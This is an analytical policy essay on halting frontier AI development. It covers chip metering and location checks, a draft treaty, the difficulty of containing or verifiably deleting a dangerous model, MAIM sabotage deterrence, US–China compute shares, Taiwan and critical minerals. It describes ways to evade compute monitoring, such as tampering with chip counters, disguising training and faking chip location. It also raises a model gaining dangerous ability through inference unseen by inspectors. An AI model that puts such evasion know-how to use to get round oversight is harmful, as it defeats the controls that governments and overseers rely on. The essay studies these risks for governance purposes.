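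Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but software that accurate could still raise many false alarms. If one job in a hundred were a training run, and the software misjudged 5% of both training runs and other jobs, it would raise about five false alarms for every run it caught. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who try to disguise their work.

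Chips could in principle record their own computation. The H100 already counts its operations and data transfers, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. One proposal would scatter 10,000 tiny security circuits across a chip, each allowing the chip to work only while a signed licence had operations left. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another proposal would put a separate guard processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. According to Ansari, no working prototype of such a meter exists. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

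Location checks are simpler. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. To fake the chip's location, a smuggler would have to extract the key and use it on another machine near the server.

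Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that uses such delays to estimate which country a chip is in. An honest owner can use it to show where its chips are, but a smuggler can choose not to install it. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends that new chips work only if they can securely confirm their location. This rule would not affect the millions of chips already in use, and a location check doesn't show what a chip is computing.

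Ansari concludes that the features a treaty would need most are the least developed. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors inside data centres and require owners to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

### Why a finished model is harder to contain

Peter Barnett, who helped write the treaty proposal, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments must act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, or a model that could help build one or be modified into one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a single cluster with a few GPUs can run it.

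The formula for training compute helps explain the gap. Producing a token takes only about 2N operations because the weights aren't adjusted, so training on D tokens takes about as much compute as producing 3D tokens. DeepSeek-V3 would have to produce about 44 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did.

The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy a model of that size in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. The 16 H100s that the treaty would leave unmonitored have a combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold such a model. Even if the treaty stopped all dangerous training, many clusters could still run a dangerous model if someone obtained one.

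A developer also could not prove that it had deleted the model, so a government that had destroyed a dangerous model would have no way to convince its rivals. Inspectors can watch workers cut a missile into pieces, but training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with versions saved during training, and a developer could easily hide one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

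Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to monitor inference too, on clusters far smaller than those used for training. They would need to recognise dangerous requests or confirm that chips were running only approved models. A model that could do AI research would be especially hard to contain, because it could discover better training methods through inference alone, and interviews with human researchers might not reveal these discoveries.

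The argument about copying and deletion is strong because it depends on little more than a model being a file, while the argument about chip numbers depends more on current methods. Models can solve harder problems if they reason for longer before answering. A million tokens of reasoning by DeepSeek-V3 would take at least 7.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about one 44-millionth of its training run, and no threshold in the table counts the computation used for reasoning. A model trained within the limit might therefore become dangerous by reasoning for longer. Barnett notes that if this took a very large amount of inference, only big clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching them. Developers can also spread training over many sites, which weakens any rule based on the size of a single cluster.

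The treaty assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the models of that time were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much through inference. Models have improved a great deal since then, so governments would have to test that assumption again before relying on it.

### Objections to a halt

The treaty would require more intrusive monitoring than most governments and companies now accept. Inspectors would examine developers' code and data, foreign officials would enter data centres that might hold military or medical secrets, and governments would track researchers' jobs. Scher and colleagues reply that rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the START nuclear treaty, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses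 more than 1,400 cameras to monitor nuclear sites. The draft also bars inspectors from removing data and allows more automated checks at sensitive sites. The comparison works well for access to buildings but less well for the research limits, since START inspectors mostly counted weapons and did not question thousands of civilian scientists about their ideas.

Critics can also object that the monitors would become too powerful. The United States and China would control the rules for everyone else, and the draft would let them disable chips remotely. Either might use research controls against political opponents or commercial rivals. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because without a halt perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest joint control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. This reply will persuade only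 readers who already think superintelligence may come soon and that somebody could control it. Others would be accepting a definite concentration of power to avoid a hypothetical one. The draft also gives smaller countries little means of restraining the two governments.

A halt would also mean losing some benefits, since a more capable general model might speed up medical research or make workers more productive. The draft treaty would preserve some of these benefits by letting people keep using existing models and researchers keep building specialised ones. Its technical body could also approve larger runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify giving up the rest. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more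 if AI came to outperform humans at every task, though such answers are guesses about something that has never happened. A halt is worth the lost benefits if the risk is about 10% and a halt would remove most of it, but the case is much weaker if the risk is far smaller or a halt would only postpone it.

Finally, a halt might end in a sudden jump. Suppose governments limited only the size of training runs, while hardware price-performance doubled every two years and training methods became three times as efficient each year. After ten years, a dollar would buy 32 times as much computing, and better methods would make each operation about 59,000 times as effective. If the limit then lapsed, developers could immediately use nearly two million times as much effective compute per dollar, with no experience of the models in between. Methods would probably improve more slowly without large experiments,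 but the jump could still be enormous.

The treaty's limits on research, chip design and chip production would prevent much of that build-up, so this objection applies more to a simple cap on training than to the full plan. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after researchers had succeeded for years in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But a treaty can collapse before then, and the existing chips would still be there. At 30% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in less than ten hours. A training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would take them about two years, or 11 weeks with a million H100s.

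Destroying the chips would give other countries much more time to respond, perhaps a decade or more, because a government that wanted to violate the limits would first have to build new factories. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying them because that would also end the use of existing AI models. Their plan instead relies on inspectors noticing a violation and on other governments being willing to act within weeks.

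## Computing power and the balance between states

Any agreement to halt AI development would have to bind both the United States and China. By most counts, the United States has five to seven times as much AI computing power as China. The value of that lead depends on how each country uses its chips and on whether China would let the United States turn the lead into lasting dominance.

### Who has the world's compute

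Most estimates of national shares go back to Epoch AI, which has counted chips in several ways.

| What the count covers | United States | China | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI clusters, by location (May 2025) | about 75% | 15% | Clusters that nobody has disclosed |
| AI chips since 2022, by the country where they ended up (October 2026) | 72% | about 10% | Chips that smugglers moved on without a customs record |
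| AI chips by owner, measured in gigawatts | not stated | about 11% | Smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad |

The cluster shares come from Epoch AI's database of large sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) also uses Epoch AI data, and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information about China's sites is public. Epoch AI based the second row on customs and production records. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* derives the 11% from Epoch AI's data on owners. Measuring in gigawatts overstates China's relative computing power, because Huawei's chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same arithmetic.

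Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty about China's share of AI computing power. Chipmakers sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and 2025. If Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right, China had about 1.9 million of them, or just under 10%. The lowest and highest estimates of smuggling would put its share at about 8% and 14%.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that Britain, Germany and Japan, all strong in older kinds of supercomputing, now have marginal shares of AI supercomputing capacity. Ownership is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures don't show who uses the chips, since customers can rent many of them remotely.

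### What a lead is worth

A country with seven times as much compute can run seven times as many copies of the same model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that this capacity matters more than having the highest-scoring model, because it limits how widely an economy can use AI. It also predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025. That was a little early, since Epoch AI still estimated a seven-month lag at the start of 2026, but it doesn't affect the argument about capacity.

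However, a country's total computing power isn't all devoted to a single national project. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, Google and Meta use a significant amount to choose which advertisements and posts to show. An American president could perhaps commandeer those chips in a war, but in peacetime they do little for the armed forces. None of these counts measures how much computing either country's military uses.

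More computing also speeds up only the computing part of a task. Suppose an army takes ten hours to find, approve and strike a missile launcher, and spends two of them analysing images. Unlimited computing would cut the total to eight hours. To save more, the army would have to change how officers make decisions and where it keeps its aircraft. For similar reasons, the Pentagon's offset strategy took most of 20 years to produce its gains. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the rivalry between the United States and China as a test of whole economies, in which the United States leads in advanced computing while China has many AI engineers and cheap models.

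Others expect the lead to compound. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says that the contest "all comes down to compute", and Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which the country with the most compute can also run the most experiments to find better methods. The cycle would be much stronger if AI systems did most of the research themselves. A lead of a year or two might then become impossible to close. This isn't established, but a government doesn't have to be sure of it to fear a rival's lead.

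### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from that fear. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no major power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it, which might endanger everyone. Other states would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since each side can foresee this, each has a reason not to try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

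The sabotage could start with spying and escalate to covert interference with a training run, then open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally missile strikes. The paper recommends that states make these steps clear to each other and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It opposes a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, because China would probably notice it and respond.

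A simple inequality (not in the paper) shows what the threat needs. A state gains by attacking if

s × p × L > K

where p is the chance that the project would otherwise let its owner dominate, L is what the attacker would then lose, s is the chance that sabotage prevents this, and K is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If L is 100, p is 20% and s is 50%, an attack pays as long as it costs less than 10. If s falls to 5%, it pays only if it costs less than 1.

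Large data centres keep s high because they are easy to find and hard to protect. A rival can also estimate p more easily because it can see construction and power lines. The threat works only against an identifiable owner with something to lose, a condition that is easier to meet when two states have more than 80% of the chips. Terrorists are much harder to deter, so the paper pairs MAIM with strict controls on chips and model weights.

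#### The critics and the replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, object to comparing MAIM with mutual assured destruction. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that has already happened, whereas under MAIM it threatens a preventive attack on a state that has so far only trained software. MAIM would also require one nuclear power to risk war with another over a danger that neither can measure. Their objection mainly concerns K, which could include nuclear war.

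In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that spies could miss a breakthrough in methods because it might leave no trace in buildings or chip orders. They could also mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and provoke an unnecessary attack. In *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis (2025), who also worked on the treaty proposal to ban large training runs, argues that states would need to set red lines well before the point of danger, because nobody knows how close any project is to that point.

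Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work without perfect information or an exact threshold, and that states can clarify what they will not tolerate over time. They most want to deter projects in which AI takes over AI research and improves itself without human involvement. They also argue that the alternatives are worse, since an unrestrained race could end in war or loss of control.

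The reply is partly right. Nuclear deterrence has also worked with vague red lines, and a company with thousands of employees is hard to keep secret from a determined intelligence agency. But sabotage may still bring only delay. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's AI compute is growing 3.3-fold a year. If American purchases continued at that pace, the United States could replace half of its chips in about four months. China would need about a year at Huawei's 2026 rate of production. Rebuilding the data centres would take longer in both countries, but the state with fewer chips would still suffer more from an exchange of attacks. That weakens its threat, which is the one that matters most for restraining the leader.

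Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as a description of the danger than as a plan for stability. States probably would consider sabotage if they thought a rival was close to dominance, but the threat of sabotage might not make the rival stop.

### When data centres get smaller

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today will need only 1,000 in two years. Scher and colleagues are not sure intelligence agencies could find a project that small. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the same reduction will take a little over four years.

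This affects followers more than leaders. A state that wants to stay ahead has to beat its rivals' best model, so it will keep using the largest clusters it can build. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, though large, has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI. MAIM might therefore restrain a leader that makes the first bid for dominance from huge, vulnerable sites, but do little about a tenth state that reaches the same ability later. More states also mean more chances for a mistake, because each pair must understand each other's threats and ten states form 45 pairs.

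Dispersing computing power could weaken deterrence under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which depends on states being able to sabotage their rivals' AI projects. A state that saw its rival moving chips underground or into hundreds of small sites might attack before the work was finished. Dispersal has the opposite effect in nuclear strategy, where missile submarines are stabilising because an enemy cannot find them and so gains nothing from striking first.

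### Taiwan

The supply of AI chips depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory and has not ruled out taking by force.

Some writers think the American controls make a war more likely. Thompson (2025), in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, argues that China has a strong reason to keep TSMC's factories running while it can buy their best chips. Once the United States cuts off that supply, a war that destroyed the factories would hurt China less and the United States more. If Chinese leaders also believed that AI would soon give the United States a decisive advantage, the factories would become an obvious target.

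Supporters of the controls can answer that the controls weaken the forces China would use in a war. China also could not simply capture the industry, because the factories need foreign machines, parts and engineers to keep working. And China still has a great deal to lose, because the controls cover only the most advanced chips. Epoch AI traced chips through the two economies and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, which is evidence that the controls have not removed its stake in Taiwan's factories. But that stake may be shrinking. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the American rule of November 2026.

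Destroying the factories would be a poor way for China to catch up. Based on Epoch AI's shares, the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if the United States never added another chip, Huawei would need about 14 years to close the gap at its 2026 rate of production, or about four if it doubled its output every year. But an attack could stop the American lead from growing, which a government might want if it feared a rival's superintelligence.

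The controls probably strengthen China's motives for war over Taiwan and weaken its ability to fight one, but nobody has a good way to measure either effect. Both are likely to be small compared with the political reasons for the dispute, which predate AI chips by decades. Building advanced chip factories outside Taiwan would reduce the damage from a war, although some Taiwanese fear that it would also reduce other countries' interest in defending the island.

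### China's hold on critical minerals

China also has a choke point, in raw materials. Besides nearly all primary gallium, it produces about 80% of the world's natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times. In April 2025 it placed export controls on seven rare earth elements, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts, and it widened the controls that October. They helped persuade Washington to back down in that year's trade war.

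The current truce suspends only part of this system. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund as saying that exporters still need licences and that the ban on sales to American military users remains in force. The state-run Global Times confirms that the suspension does not affect the military ban, which is a separate clause of the 2024 notice.

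Mineral controls act faster than chip controls, because a factory that runs out of a material may have to stop within weeks, while a country that can't get new AI chips can keep using its old ones. But mineral controls are probably easier to escape in the long run. ASML is the only company that has sold EUV machines, whereas Germany and Hungary both produced primary gallium until the mid-2010s and stopped mainly because Chinese producers were cheaper. With subsidies and a few years, other countries could produce gallium again.

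China therefore has a reason to threaten more often than it acts, since every real cut-off encourages buyers to pay for other sources. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* points out that Beijing could have retaliated for the November chip rule by letting the suspension lapse. Beijing instead extended it for two months, which keeps the threat available.

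### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The earlier meetings produced a framework for tariff cuts, an agreement to communicate better about the risks of AI, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The AI agreement included a safety channel between the two governments, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

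The Shenzhen meeting added little that outsiders can check. NDTV reported that the Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and CNA noted that it didn't mention chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That is broader than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a long list drawn up by software. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI, but doesn't specify them.

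Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. As of early December, the expected topics were trade, AI regulation and Taiwan, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' site. Meanwhile, both governments have prepared new measures to put pressure on each other. In late November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. According to the German article, China will require export licences for certain walking and wheeled-leg robots from 29 December and may restrict some AI products next.

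Time is also short because a new Congress meets in January. The Democrats won the midterm elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted in a syndicated report published by NDTV, says they are signalling that they will press for stricter chip controls. Xi wants calm before a party congress in 2027. Both presidents therefore have reasons to extend the truce, but neither has offered to trade away the measures the other most dislikes. An incident channel and a promise about military decisions could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, even if the dispute over chips continues.

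### Sharing compute with other states

About 18% of the world's AI compute is in countries other than the United States and China. American policymakers have to decide how much of the supply to offer those countries, and on what terms.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States cannot match China's scale alone, because China has a protected home market and enormous production capacity. A coalition, it argues, could give its members' companies enough customers to compete. Egan proposes keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, while giving other partners enough computing for less advanced uses. She warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies, some of whom already want non-American computing.

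A country that only rents computing power from American companies has good reason to want its own chips, because a diplomatic quarrel could cut off the software its hospitals or tax office depend on. With those chips, local scientists could also study problems that interest no American company. Concern about concentrated power is another argument for wider access, since five companies in one country already own most of the world's computing power.

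Wider ownership would also have drawbacks. It would give smugglers more places to buy chips and thieves more places to run stolen weights, and it would bring more states into the contest that MAIM is supposed to keep stable. It would also leave fewer chips for other buyers, since chip production has become the binding limit on new AI capacity (CNAS, 2026). A 2025 agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about one in twelve of those that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

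Egan's two levels seem the better starting point, because most of what a hospital or a university needs is far below the frontier. The arrangement would work only if partners trusted the supplier, and American policy has changed too often to earn much trust. Egan recommended in 2025 that Washington draw Brazil closer with a tailored partnership. In November 2026 Washington put Brazil on the list of countries that need a licence for AI chips, but exempted American companies building there. For Brazilian firms that want a second supplier, Huawei has few chips to spare for now, though it may have more by 2030.
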